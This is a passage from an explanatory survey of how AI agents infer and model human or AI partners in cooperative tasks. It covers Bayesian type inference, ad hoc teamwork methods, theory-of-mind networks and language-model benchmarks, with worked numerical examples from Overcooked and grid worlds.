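An agent can act only on the most likely type of partner, or weigh its options against every type it considers possible. Suppose it thinks there is a 60% chance that the person fills pots and a 40% chance that they serve soup. Fetching a dish is worth 10 points if the person fills pots, but nothing if they serve soup, because both cooks would end up holding dishes. Fetching an onion is worth 6 points if the person fills pots and 8 if they serve soup. An agent that considers only the more likely type fetches the dish and gains 6 points on average, while one that weighs both fetches the onion and gains 6.8.

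An agent may also benefit from acting just to find out what its partner is like. In Counter Circuit, suppose there is a 30% chance that the person will pick up onions passed across the counter. A plan that relies on passing yields ten soups if they do and four if they don't, while carrying everything round the counter yields seven either way. Without more information, the AI should carry, because passing yields only 5.8 soups on average. But if the AI first puts one onion on the counter and watches whether the person takes it, it can then choose the better plan. If this test reduces output by half a soup, the AI can expect 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 7 − 0.5 = 7.4 soups.

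Random moves can also reveal a partner's type, but Albrecht and Stone warn that such moves may influence the partner in unintended ways. For example, the person might take the onion for clutter and start keeping the counter clear. Some methods therefore calculate how each action would change both the agent's beliefs and the rest of the game. An approximation that needs less computation considers only one change of belief and assumes that the agent learns nothing afterwards.

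### Joining a team without prior agreement

Types have been especially useful in ad hoc teamwork, where an agent must cooperate with others without having trained with them or agreed on a plan. Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010) introduced the problem in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* with the example of several strangers who rush to help a cyclist after a bad fall in a foreign park. One should call an ambulance, another should check the cyclist's breathing and another should look for a doctor, but they don't all speak the same language or know who has a phone or first-aid training. Rescue robots from different countries could face the same difficulty after an earthquake.

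Stone and colleagues challenged other researchers to build an agent that could work with unfamiliar teammates, and proposed a way to test it. The tester takes a team that can already do the task, replaces one member, chosen at random, with the new agent, and records the team's score. After repeating this with many teams and tasks, the tester compares the total score with that of a rival agent placed in the same positions.

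The designer can change only the newcomer, so any improvement has to come from how the newcomer treats its teammates. Stone and Sarit Kraus analysed a simple case in which an expert takes turns with a learner. The expert knows the average reward from each of three options. The learner can't choose the best one, and always picks whichever of the other two has given more reward so far. The expert can sometimes help the team by choosing a worse option itself, so that the learner sees the reward from that option.

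Stone and colleagues compared a good newcomer to someone with a toolbox, who has a tool for each class of teammate and a way to tell which class they are facing. In *Making Friends on the Fly*, Barrett, Rosenfeld and colleagues built two such toolboxes, both named PLASTIC. One of them, PLASTIC-Model, uses records of each earlier teammate's play to learn a model that predicts its actions. When it joins a new team, it updates the probability of each model and simulates many possible futures to plan its own actions. Each simulation picks a model at random according to the current probabilities, so the plan takes all the models into account.

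Planning of this kind can be too slow for a complex game such as robot soccer. Barrett and Stone's *Cooperating with Unknown Teammates in Complex Domains* introduced PLASTIC-Policy for such cases. It learns a complete policy for playing alongside each earlier team, then follows the policy for whichever team the new one most resembles. To find that team, it takes a situation the new team has just been in, looks up the most similar one in its records of each earlier team, and compares what happened next.

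An agent could also try to fit in by copying its teammates, but it would copy their weaknesses too. Barrett and colleagues tested this in a grid game where predators work together to catch a prey. On a five-by-five grid, an agent that planned perfectly and knew exactly how its teammates behaved helped to catch the prey 93 times in 500 steps with one kind of teammate and 81 times with another. An agent that copied its teammates helped to catch it 68 and 64 times, respectively.

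In harder tests, PLASTIC joined more than 40 unfamiliar teams in the grid game and seven in simulated soccer. Independent developers had built these teams, with no guarantee that they resembled the earlier ones. PLASTIC still found enough similarities to adapt quickly.

### A specialist for each group

Keeping a separate policy for every past partner is wasteful if many of them behave alike. Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, group training partners by how well they play together. They first train pairs of agents in Overcooked, giving each agent its own random rewards for events such as picking up a plate, so that the agents develop different habits. For pairs *A* and *B*, the similarity is

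*s*(*A*, *B*) = [*J*(*A*₁, *B*₂) + *J*(*B*₁, *A*₂)] / [*J*(*A*₁, *A*₂) + *J*(*B*₁, *B*₂)],

where *J*(*A*₁, *B*₂) is the average score when the first cook of pair *A* plays with the second cook of pair *B*. If the pairs score 200 and 160 on their own, but 60 and 48 after swapping partners, their similarity is 108 / 360 = 0.3. A value of 1 means that swapping costs nothing.

The similarity score depends on the kitchen as well as the cooks. The average scores in *OvercookedV2* would give a similarity of 0.99 in Cramped Room but 0.36 in Counter Circuit. Two cooks with different habits can therefore count as similar in a kitchen where the difference doesn't affect the score.

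A clustering algorithm groups similar pairs together and chooses the number of groups automatically. Ni and colleagues then train a specialist for each group, a policy that is a best response to that group alone.

A signalling game shows why a single policy trained with every partner may do worse. In each of 16 rounds, Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends Bob one of four letters. Bob gains a point for guessing the number correctly and loses one for guessing wrongly, and either player can quit the round for 0 points. Bob then learns the number. Each pair that trains together develops its own code, which is one of 24 ways to match the letters to the numbers.

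When Bob doesn't know Alice's code, a blind guess is right one time in four and loses half a point on average, so always bailing out is safer. He can do much better by remembering what he learns. Knowing what one letter means leaves only 6 of the 24 codes possible, a second letter leaves 2, and a third identifies the code. Even if Bob just bails out whenever he sees a new letter and otherwise repeats the letter's last meaning, he can expect about 12 points out of 16.

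A single policy could learn to do this, but training can get stuck on a cautious policy that treats every Alice alike. In Ni and colleagues' experiment, the single policy did about as well as their method when it trained with few Alices, but fell behind as the number grew.

In the kitchen, the agent has to choose a specialist while it is cooking. For each group, Ni and colleagues train a neural network to predict the partner's intention, which they define as its next use of an object, such as putting an onion in a particular pot. They also train a general network on all the groups together. The agent starts with a random specialist. At every time step, it switches to the group whose network's predictions have so far been closest to those of the general network. Bayes' rule would instead score each group directly on what the partner did.

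Ni and colleagues compared their method with a single policy trained with the whole pool of partners. Their method did as well or better in six of seven kitchens when the cooks could see everything, and in all seven when the cooks' view was restricted. In the Counter Circuit kitchen, enlarging the training pool from 5 to 75 partners improved both methods, but it helped their specialist policies more than the single policy.

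The agent doesn't seem to need a detailed account of its partner's intentions. The networks normally distinguished 44 intentions, but average scores were similar when they predicted only the six basic actions. A rival method that chose specialists by a Bayesian update picked the ideal action at least as often, but its average score was lower.

All the partners in these tests were programs, and the unfamiliar ones came from the same training method as the familiar ones. The training labels also assume that partners never change their minds partway through a task or press the wrong button. People do both, so the results may not hold for them.

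### Writing the candidates as programs

PLASTIC and the specialists depend on having met similar partners before, but a language model can propose new candidates on the spot. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write short computer programs that might explain what a partner has been doing. The method, called ROTE (Representing Others' Trajectories as Executables), is based on the idea that much everyday behaviour follows a script. For example, a driver who sees someone step onto a crossing can expect them to walk to the other side, without knowing where they are going after that. In the kitchen, a program might tell a cook with empty hands to fetch an onion, a cook with an onion to take it to the nearest pot with room, and a cook who finds every pot full to fetch a dish.

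The language model receives the partner's recent actions and what the partner could see, and writes 30 programs in Python. Each program outputs one action for any situation. A program's initial weight is the probability that the language model assigned to its text, which tends to favour shorter programs. ROTE then adjusts the weights using Bayes' rule and replaces programs that predicted none of the observed actions. To predict the partner's next action, it runs the programs on the current situation and chooses the action with the highest total weight.

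People rarely follow a script exactly, so ROTE gives the action that a program predicts a probability of 1 − ε and divides ε equally among the other actions. With six possible actions and ε = 0.1, a correct prediction multiplies a program's weight by 0.9 and a wrong one multiplies it by 0.1 / 5 = 0.02, a 45-fold difference. Suppose two programs start with equal weights, and one predicts 17 of 20 moves correctly while the other predicts 15. The two extra correct predictions favour the better program by 45² = 2,025 to 1. With ε = 0.5, they would favour it by only 25 to 1. A larger ε therefore makes each observed move count for less, much as a smaller β does in inverse planning.

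Odds of 2,025 to 1 can be misleading because the calculation treats each move as independent evidence, when both extra hits might come from a single walk along one wall.

### How well ROTE predicts people

Jha and colleagues tested ROTE in a grid world where agents can move around and carry coloured blocks. They wrote ten scripts, from pacing up and down to taking a green block to a corner. Ten people then acted out their own interpretation of each script for 30 moves. Another 25 people watched the first 20 moves of a person's round and predicted the next five.

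On average, ROTE predicted people's moves about as well as these viewers did. It did better on some repetitive routines, such as moving up when possible and otherwise down, or walking in an L shape. The viewers were much better at predicting a clockwise patrol of the grid and tasks with a goal, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner.

The viewers had one advantage over ROTE. They saw three earlier rounds by the same player, while ROTE was given only the current one. But the players were following scripts, which suits ROTE because it is designed to detect scripts. People cooking a meal together might be harder to predict.

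Jha and colleagues also compared ROTE with other methods. In the table, the grid-world figures are for predicting several moves ahead. The household figures are for predicting which of 19 possible actions a simulated assistant, controlled by a language model, would take next. Each figure is the method's best result across three language models.

| Method | Scripted agents in the grid world | People in the grid world | Household assistant |
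|---|---|---|---|
| ROTE | 52% | 33% | 54% |
| Asking a language model directly | 34% | 18% | 33% |
| Inverse planning with a language model | 20% | 16% | 5% |
| Guessing at random | 17% | 17% | 5% |

ROTE predicted people's moves correctly only a third of the time, which was twice as often as chance. The other two methods did no better than chance with people. This is weak evidence against inverse planning in general, because the version tested relied on three small language models and scored zero in every test with two of them. Jha and colleagues suggest that stronger models may also improve ROTE's predictions.

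A program that predicts an agent's behaviour can remain useful when the surroundings change. After watching an agent for 20 moves in one grid, ROTE used the same programs to predict the agent's behaviour in another grid. It was less accurate there, but still beat the other methods. The first prediction is slow because ROTE has to write the programs, but later ones are quick because it only has to run them. The other methods that use language models have to generate new text for every prediction.

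An explanation in plain code or words can still be wrong. In one example, the language model described an agent on patrol as exploring at random. ROTE also predicts only actions, without estimating what the partner believes or wants.

### When no candidate fits

As with a list of proposed goals, the right answer may be missing from the candidates, and an agent using Bayes' rule can still become almost certain of a bad one. Suppose one program correctly predicts 50 of a person's 100 moves and the only other candidate predicts 40. With ε = 0.1, the odds in favour of the better program are 45¹⁰ to 1, or about 34 million billion to 1, even though it is wrong half the time. The agent can avoid false confidence by tracking how often its leading candidate is right.

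Bayes' rule can also eliminate a good candidate too soon. If a model assigns zero probability to an action and the partner then takes it, the model's own probability falls to zero permanently. Albrecht and Stone cite a 1993 theorem by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer that guarantees accurate predictions in the long run, provided the initial beliefs give some probability to everything that could happen. A set of rigid models can easily fail this condition. ROTE allows for a margin of error, so a single mistake doesn't reduce any program's probability to zero.

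Barrett and colleagues use a gentler update in PLASTIC:

new weight ∝ (1 − η × loss) × old weight,

where the loss is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the observed action, and η is at most 0.5. Even a completely wrong prediction therefore costs a model no more than half its weight, before rescaling.

A good model might predict 19 of 20 moves with certainty but give the other move no chance, while a second model always gives each of six actions an equal chance. Bayes' rule would eliminate the good model and leave the agent guessing at random. With η = 0.5, the gentler update favours the good model by about 24,000 to 1. However, it takes longer to rule out bad models, since ten completely wrong predictions reduce a model's weight only about a thousandfold. Barrett and colleagues expected the benefit to outweigh this delay when the agent has never met its partner, and informal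 tests supported them.

Another solution is to add candidates. PLASTIC can build a new model by combining a brief record of its new teammates with its long records of old ones. Albrecht and Stone describe a 2003 method that matches each new agent to the closest known type or creates a new type for it. ROTE similarly replaces failed programs, which helped most when it started with only a few programs.

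### Estimating what a partner can do

Types are often tied to one task. Knowing that someone likes to fill the pots in Counter Circuit doesn't help much when they are tidying a bedroom. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues, 2026) estimates what a partner is able to do, because this can stay the same across tasks.

An AI can describe its partner with a list of yes-or-no capabilities, such as whether the partner can chop vegetables. Ten capabilities give 1,024 possible lists. After each shared task, the AI samples 500 lists and plans how the team would have done the task if each list were correct. It keeps the lists whose plans resemble what happened. If 80% of the kept lists include chopping, the AI estimates an 80% chance that its partner can chop.

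In a simulated household with 20 capabilities, the method identified nearly all of them within five tasks. The simulated partner could correct the AI's actions when they conflicted with the partner's own plan. As the AI learned, the share of actions needing correction fell from about 75% to below 30% with a partner that had few limitations, and to below 5% with a partner that had many.

In a version of Overcooked, the AI judged about eight of ten capabilities correctly and gave its partner fewer impossible jobs. But the share of corrections hardly changed for two of the three simulated partners. The cooks could often divide the work in several equally good ways, so knowing what the partner could do didn't reveal which one it would choose.

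People were harder to judge. Tisnikar and colleagues recorded 15 people playing 15 rounds each while the game blocked certain actions. The original method misjudged between 46% and 75% of their capabilities, depending on which actions were blocked, whereas tossing a coin would misjudge 50%. The method considered only one plan for each possible list of capabilities, so it often rejected the correct list because the person had done the task differently. Considering up to 50 varied plans for each list reduced the errors to between 27% and 39%.

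Even the improved method had little advantage over assuming that people could do everything. In two of the three set-ups, players lacked three of the ten capabilities, so this assumption would have been wrong 30% of the time. The improved method was wrong 29% of the time in one and 27% in the other. Tisnikar and colleagues used only recordings, so they didn't test whether the estimates would help an AI work with people.

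An agent could estimate its partner's preferences and capabilities together. If a person cooking with an AI always leaves the chopping to it, they may be unable to chop or may prefer other jobs. An AI that misreads a preference as an inability might never offer to share the chopping, even when that would be faster.

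## How do neural networks learn to represent other agents?

A neural network stores what it has learned about a partner as numbers, whereas ROTE stores it as code that a person can read. Training adjusts these numbers to make them useful, so nobody has to list goals, types or programs in advance. But the network usually needs far more data, and it is harder to tell what it has learned.

### Copying recorded behaviour

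The simplest method is behaviour cloning, which trains a network to predict the action that a person took in each recorded situation. Carroll and colleagues built their model of human cooks this way. The network receives a description of the kitchen and gives a probability to each of the six actions. Training reduces its average loss, which for one recorded action *a* in state *s* is

loss = −log π(*a* | *s*),

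where π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the network gave to that action. A probability of 0.8 costs 0.22 and a probability of 0.1 costs 2.30, so confident mistakes are expensive.

Carroll and colleagues had about 16 recorded games, or 18,000 time steps, for each kitchen. But a kitchen with 12 free squares allows 33,792 combinations of where two cooks stand, which way they face and what they hold, before counting what is in the pots. Because the data were so limited, Carroll and colleagues designed the network's inputs by hand. The cloned cooks still got stuck sometimes, for example by repeatedly walking into each other, until a rule made them take a random action. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* later compared clones with people by how much of the cooking and delivering each player did, and found that the clones didn't cover the full range of human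 play.

A clone, a network trained to copy an expert's actions, is most likely to fail in situations missing from its training data, and its own mistakes can lead it into them. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) explain in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that a clone erring with probability ε in the situations an expert visits can make as many as *T*²ε mistakes over *T* steps. Suppose a cloned cook errs once in a thousand steps in familiar situations, but gets every step wrong after its first mistake. It would average about 19 wrong steps over 200 steps and 71 over 400, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the errors. If it could recover immediately after each mistake, it would average 0.2 and 0.4 wrong steps.

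These errors build up when a clone plays a whole game, for instance as a simulated person for an AI to practise with. A clone that only predicts a real person's next move starts from the real situation each time, so its earlier mistakes don't carry over. It can still go wrong if the person does something new.

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The clone acts, an expert states what they would have done in each situation it reached, and the clone trains again with these answers added. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents (2026)* notes that this makes the guaranteed limit on errors grow in proportion to the length of the task instead of its square. This only helps if an expert could recover quickly from the clone's mistakes. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning (2020)* proved that without further assumptions, no algorithm can avoid errors growing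 with the square of the task's length in the worst case. DAgger is also awkward for modelling ordinary people, who would have to say what they would do in a long series of odd situations. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need? (2024)* mentions another precaution, which is to add noise while recording demonstrations so that the data include some recoveries from small errors.

More data wouldn't solve every problem, because a clone trained on many people averages their habits. Suppose half the recorded players go clockwise round Coordination Ring and half go anticlockwise. A clone whose only input is the current state gives each direction a probability of 0.5 at the start of a trip, even after a long time playing with the same person.

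### The Machine Theory of Mind network

Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, trained a network to adapt its predictions to whichever agent it was watching. Their network, ToMnet, became a starting point for many later methods. It has three parts:

- The character network reads an agent's past episodes and summarises each as a list of numbers. The sum of these lists represents what the agent is generally like.
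- The mental-state network reads the current episode so far, together with the character summary, and produces a second summary.
- The prediction network receives both summaries and the current state, and predicts what the agent will do.

ToMnet predicts the agent's next action, the objects it will pick up and the squares where it will spend its time. Training reduces the sum of three losses with equal weight,

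*L* = *L*(action) + *L*(objects) + *L*(squares),

each of which is smaller when the network gave a higher probability to what happened. Nothing in this sum specifies what the summaries should contain. The first two networks learn to keep whatever helps the third one predict. Because ToMnet trains on many agents, its weights come to capture what agents have in common, and the summaries capture what is special about one of them.

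In a simple experiment, each agent chose among five moves with fixed probabilities. In one population, most agents had a single move they nearly always made, while in another, agents varied their moves much more. After an agent has stepped left once, Bayes' rule gives a 96% chance that it will step left next time in the first population, but only 25% in the second. ToMnet learned to approximate these probabilities from examples alone.

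Rabinowitz and colleagues then used agents that each preferred one of four objects. A fifth of the agents also received a large penalty for each step. If an agent had made a long detour to an orange object, ToMnet predicted it would head for orange from anywhere in the next maze. If the agent had taken the nearest object, ToMnet predicted it would probably take another nearby object.

Harder tests used agents that were themselves neural networks. Some were blind, some could see nearby squares but had no memory, and some had both sight and memory. ToMnet trained on 120 of these agents and made predictions about 120 others. The table shows its loss for predicting the next action and the typical (geometric mean) probability it gave the correct action, calculated from that loss. Random guessing would give 20%.

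| Version of ToMnet | Loss | Probability of the correct action |
|---|---|---|
| Current state only | 1.12 | 33% |
| With the mental-state summary | 0.98 | 38% |
| With the character summary | 0.86 | 42% |
| With both | 0.73 | 48% |
| With both, but the character summary of another agent | 1.69 | 18% |

ToMnet also separated the agents without memory into two groups that followed walls in opposite directions, a difference its makers hadn't noticed.

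The best-known experiment is based on the Sally-Anne test from developmental psychology, in which someone moves an object while its owner is away and a child has to say where the owner will look. In the gridworld version, an agent saw the blue object it wanted but first had to visit another square. When it got there, the objects sometimes swapped places. The agent could see only two squares in each direction. It was much less likely to turn back if the swap happened in view, but went back as before if the swap happened out of view. ToMnet could see the whole grid, yet it correctly predicted that the agent would return to where the blue object had been, though it overestimated how much distant swaps would affect the agent.

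A paper in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind (2025)* tested a variant of ToMnet and attributed its success mainly to patterns in the training data, about 10% of which involved false beliefs. Rabinowitz and colleagues had partly answered this objection, because their ToMnet produced the same result when its training data included no swaps. But it could have succeeded by learning that agents don't react to changes more than two squares away, a rule that gives the right answer in these mazes without representing beliefs.

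ToMnet also needed a lot of data, training on two million batches of 16 examples in most experiments. Its input always covered the whole grid. It only predicted what other agents would do and never acted itself, so these experiments don't show whether its predictions would help an agent that has to act.

### Using one's own policy as the model

An agent that already knows how to pursue goals can use this knowledge to interpret others. *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu, Denton and colleagues, 2018) calls its version of this approach Self Other-Modeling. The agent's network takes in the state, the agent's own goal and its estimate of the partner's goal, and outputs a probability for each action.

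To interpret a partner, the agent runs its own policy network from the partner's position. It then adjusts its estimate of the partner's goal, usually ten times per step, to make the partner's last action more probable under that network. This resembles inverse planning, with the agent's policy in place of a planner.

One test was a game in which two agents collected coins of three colours. Each agent had a secret colour, and both received the same reward:

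(coins of *A*'s colour)² + (coins of *B*'s colour)² − (coins of the third colour)².

Collecting four coins of each agent's secret colour and none of the third colour earns 32 points, while collecting four of one secret colour and two of each other colour earns only 16. An agent therefore benefits from working out its partner's colour. Agents using Self Other-Modeling collected clearly more coins of their partner's colour than of the third, while agents trained by the three rival methods collected equal numbers of both. Two of those rival methods included a network that correctly predicted the partner's next action about half the time, but the agents hadn't learned to use these predictions to tell their partner's colour from the third.

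Across three games, agents using Self Other-Modeling converged on their partner's true goal in about 60–80% of episodes. In a competitive game, they beat agents using rival methods 75–80% of the time. Their advantage was smaller in a game where one agent had to hold a door open for the other, because each agent had to learn both roles before it could use its own policy to explain its partner's behaviour.

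An agent that uses its own policy to infer a partner's goal assumes that the partner would act as it does. Suppose an AI cook always carries onions to a pot by going clockwise around the kitchen, and a person carrying an onion to the same pot sets off anticlockwise. Under the AI's own policy, a cook heading to that pot would be unlikely to go that way, so the AI may wrongly infer that the person has a different goal.

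### Learning from one's own view alone

ToMnet and Self Other-Modeling both need to see what the partner does. Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht (2020), in *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, removed this requirement with a method called LIAM (Local Information Agent Modelling). Imagine a kitchen where a wall hides the person from the AI. In training, the designers record what both cooks see and do. A network called the encoder receives only the AI's side and produces a latent representation, a list of numbers that summarises it. A second network, the decoder, uses these numbers to reconstruct what the person saw and did. The loss at each step is

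(reconstructed observation − real observation)² − log P(real action).

To keep this loss low, the encoder has to pick up clues in the AI's own view. For instance, if an onion appears on the counter, the person has just put it there. After training, the designers discard the decoder, and the AI chooses its actions using its own observation and the encoder's numbers.

In one test game, two agents each had to reach a landmark of their own colour, but each could see only the other's colour. They could exchange messages. After ten steps, LIAM had identified both the partner's action and the agent's own colour with over 90% accuracy. The agent could learn its own colour by reconstructing its partner's view, which included that colour. In one episode, a red agent first headed for the blue landmark, then corrected itself after seeing how its partner reacted to several messages.

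In all three test games, LIAM scored closer to an agent that could always see its partner's observations and actions than to an agent with no partner model. A network trained to identify which of ten known partners it was facing did nearly as well as LIAM in the colour game, where the partners used clearly different messages, but worse in the other two games, where it couldn't tell the partners apart.

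LIAM can't work if the partner's actions don't affect what the agent observes, because it then learns only an average over all the partners it met in training. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner (2026)* adds a separate estimate of a hidden partner's location, which spreads probability over the areas the partner could have reached since it was last in view. *ToM2Vec (2026)* trains a language model to predict a compressed form of its partner's reasoning.

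The methods differ most in what information they need.

| Method | Needed in training | Needed in use |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Recorded situations and actions | The current situation |
| ToMnet | Many episodes from many agents | The agent's past episodes, its current episode and the current state |
| Self Other-Modeling | A list of goals, rewards from play and a view of the partner's actions | A view of the partner's actions, and time to adjust the estimated goal at each step |
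| LIAM | The partner's observations and actions | Only the agent's own observations and actions |

LIAM needs the other agent's observations during training. These are easy to get from programs but hard to get from people, because nobody can record exactly what a person notices. Like many types, most learned partner models are also tied to one task, as Tisnikar and colleagues note.

### Choosing what to represent

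LIAM reconstructs the partner's current observation and action, but these may not be the most useful things to know. In rock-paper-scissors, a player mainly needs to predict the opponent's next move, while a chess player also has to think about positions several moves ahead. Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the best representation of intention therefore depends on the task. Their method, MIX, trains four encoders, each to predict something different:

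- the other agents' next actions
- what the other agents currently observe
- the state of the game a few steps later
- the modelling agent's own future rewards.

A further network combines the four results, *e*₁ to *e*₄, into one representation:

*z* = *w*₁*e*₁ + *w*₂*e*₂ + *w*₃*e*₃ + *w*₄*e*₄.

The weights add up to 1 and can differ for each number in the lists. This network trains together with the agent's policy, so it learns to give more weight to whatever improves the score. Like LIAM, MIX needs the other agents' observations and actions only during training.

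Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues tested each encoder separately in four games. Predicting future rewards worked best in a chase game and a food-gathering game but poorly in simplified poker. In poker, predicting the opponent's observations worked best because they include the hidden card. Predicting actions worked well in football but badly in most games. Every encoder did poorly in at least one game. MIX matched or beat all of them in three games and did slightly worse than the best one in poker.

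MIX also matched or beat three earlier methods, including LIAM, in most tests. Its lead was clearest in football and against groups of opponents with very different habits. Its advantage doesn't seem to come only from having more to predict, since one encoder trained on all four predictions did worse. The extra computing time is modest. In the chase game, each decision took 5.2 milliseconds, compared with 2.7 for LIAM and 1.8 for an agent with no model. The other agents were programs with fixed policies, so the results don't show how well MIX would work with people who change their behaviour.

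### Partner models without a special module

An agent may also learn to represent its partner without a component designed to do so. Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, tested this in Overcooked. Their agent's recurrent network carried a memory of 128 numbers from one time step to the next. The agent was rewarded mainly for delivering soup, with some rewards early in training for preparing it. It was never rewarded for predicting its partner.

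The partners differed in how quickly they could prepare ingredients and serve soup. A fast partner might act every other time step, and a slow one only once every ten steps. The agent had an extra action that assigned its partner to one of the two jobs, so it could deliver more soup if it knew what each partner was good at.

In tests with unfamiliar partners, this agent outscored one without memory and one trained with a single partner. It also tended to give partners whichever job they did faster. In another experiment, Mon-Williams and colleagues replaced the partner halfway through a round with one that had the opposite strengths. The agent reassigned the jobs, and the rate of soup deliveries rose again.

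Mon-Williams and colleagues used probes to look for information about the partner in the agent's network. A probe is a simple classifier trained on a network's internal numbers while the network stays fixed. Here, it scored each possible speed using a weighted sum of the 128 numbers. They trained the probes on 16 of every 20 rounds with each partner and tested them on the other four. If a probe succeeds on new rounds, the internal numbers contain information about the partner's speed in a form that is easy to read out.

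At the start of a round, the probes did no better than chance, as expected. They became more accurate as the agent gained experience with its partner. The improvement was greatest for the agent that had trained with many partners and could assign their jobs. It was smallest for an agent that had trained with just as many partners but couldn't assign jobs, which did worse even than the agent trained with only one partner. Meeting varied partners was therefore not enough unless the agent could also act on what it learned about them.

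While setting up the experiment, Mon-Williams and colleagues also found that if the agent worked too fast, it settled on a policy that ignored its partner's abilities, presumably because it could do most of the work alone.

They also trained "blind" agents that could sense only their own square and what they were holding. Their partners prepared ingredients with varying reliability. Agents trained with varied partners delivered 9.4 soups per round, compared with 5.8 for those trained with one partner and 1.1 for those without memory. The scores show that the agents adapted, but the agents could have done so just by noticing how often the soup was ready.

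Training may not produce such representations every time. Mon-Williams and colleagues trained the agent five times for each kitchen and analysed only the highest-scoring version.

### What a probe can and can't show

Probes can succeed even if a network has learned nothing about its partner, because even an untrained recurrent network mixes past observations into its memory, including traces of what the partner did. To check for this, Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues trained a probe to identify the opponent from MIX's representations and ran the same probe on an untrained encoder. MIX's representations gave better results in all three games tested, and in poker the untrained encoder was close to chance. Mon-Williams and colleagues instead compared their probes with ones trained on random numbers, which measures chance accuracy but not how much an untrained network would retain.

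A probe may also find information that has no effect on what the agent does. An AI cook's memory might record the colour of a person's hat because the hat was in view, and a probe could then find the colour, even if the AI would act the same way whatever the person wore. Rabinowitz and colleagues, for example, trained some of their gridworld agents to report their estimate of where each object was. The reports came from the same internal numbers as the agents' moves, but the agents didn't use the reports to choose their moves.

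A probe can also miss information that the agent uses. If the probe is a simple classifier, it can only add up weighted numbers from the network, so it may fail if the network encodes the partner's speed in a more complicated combination of them.

Researchers can test whether a network uses some information by changing that information and seeing what happens. When Rabinowitz and colleagues gave ToMnet the character summary of the wrong agent, its predictions became worse than random guessing, so it must have been relying on the summary.

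Mon-Williams and colleagues didn't alter their agent's memory in this way. The agent changed the assignments when its partner changed, which shows that it responded to the partner's speeds. But the probes might have detected something else, such as a record of the agent's own recent instructions, which also depended on those speeds. A direct test would be to edit the memory of an agent whose partner serves soup quickly, so that the probe reads "slow", and see whether the agent moves the partner to another job.

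## How do language models infer what a partner wants?

A language model learns from text that includes many descriptions of what people did and why. It can therefore guess what a stranger is trying to do without first training on the behaviour of similar partners, which ToMnet and LIAM need to do. If someone takes plates, forks and glasses out of a cupboard, a language model can suggest that they are setting the table, even if nobody listed that goal in advance. ROTE uses this knowledge to write programs that predict a partner's actions. Other methods use it to infer goals and beliefs, and differ mainly in how they check the model's guesses against what the partner does.

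### Answering questions and acting on the answers

Researchers usually test a language model's theory of mind by giving it a story and asking what a character believes. An agent working with a partner has to notice without being asked that the partner's belief matters. If a cook has miscounted the onions in a pot, a model may correctly say what the cook believes when asked, but to be useful it has to add the missing onion or mention it. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu et al., 2026) calls the ability to answer questions about beliefs "literal theory of mind" and the ability to act on them unprompted "functional theory of mind".

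They tested both with 300 tasks in simulated houses, mostly for teams of two or three agents. Each agent can enter only some of the rooms, has some private information and can send only a few messages. For example, one agent might put a bowl on a table in a room its partner can't enter. If the partner needs to know the bowl is there, the first agent has to realise this and use one of its messages to tell the partner. In some tasks, a third agent also needs to know that the second one knows.

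A team completes a task if every object ends up in the right place or condition. After each attempt, the agents also answer questions about what the others know. Juneja and colleagues kept only tasks that a team could complete when every agent had all the private information, so that failures would reflect poor coordination rather than poor physical execution. Without this check, 51% of the generated tasks were physically impossible.

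The table gives the percentage of single attempts that succeeded, for the four models with complete results.

| Model | Standard tasks completed | Standard questions answered | Hard tasks completed | Hard questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2 | 27.5 | 6.7 | 63.3 |
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5 | 27.5 | 4.2 | 42.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 3.3 | 44.2 |
| o3 | 12.5 | 34.2 | 5.0 | 52.5 |

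Juneja and colleagues emphasise that none of the seven models they tested completed any hard task in all three attempts, although the models answered 45% of the questions correctly on average. Requiring three successes is stricter than requiring one correct answer, so single attempts give a fairer comparison. Even on single attempts, the gap between answering questions and completing hard tasks is large.

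Models don't always answer questions better than they complete tasks, though. On the standard tasks, both Gemini models did the reverse. A program wrote the hard tasks after seeing examples, 90% of which current models had failed to complete. This favored tasks that are hard to carry out, but didn't make the questions harder. The questions also came at the end, when an agent may have learned things it didn't know when it had to act. So the results show that a model can answer well and still work badly with a partner, but not that this is generally the case.

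Juneja and colleagues examined 40 failed attempts and attributed 37 to problems with who knew what. In one, an agent knew which cabinet the team needed, but told its partners only after they had put the object on the wrong one. Another agent kept asking a partner to do something in a room the partner couldn't enter.

The newest OpenAI model in these tests was GPT-5.4, and OpenAI has since released stronger ones. The program also designed the hard tasks around the weaknesses of models from that time, so the best current models may score above zero.

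### AutoToM

In ordinary inverse planning, a researcher decides beforehand whether to include only goals or beliefs as well. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, let a language model make this choice for each new question. Their method has five steps:

1. The language model reads the story and lists what happened at each time step.
2. It chooses the mental variables that seem necessary, such as what the character has seen, believes or wants. At first it considers only the last time step.
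3. It proposes a few possible values for each variable and discards the implausible ones.
4. It estimates the probabilities that link the variables, such as how likely an action is given a certain belief and goal. Bayes' rule then turns these estimates into a probability for each answer.
5. If the result is too uncertain, the method adds a variable or an earlier time step and calculates again.

The method uses a score to decide when to stop:

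*U* = −*H* − 0.02*n*.

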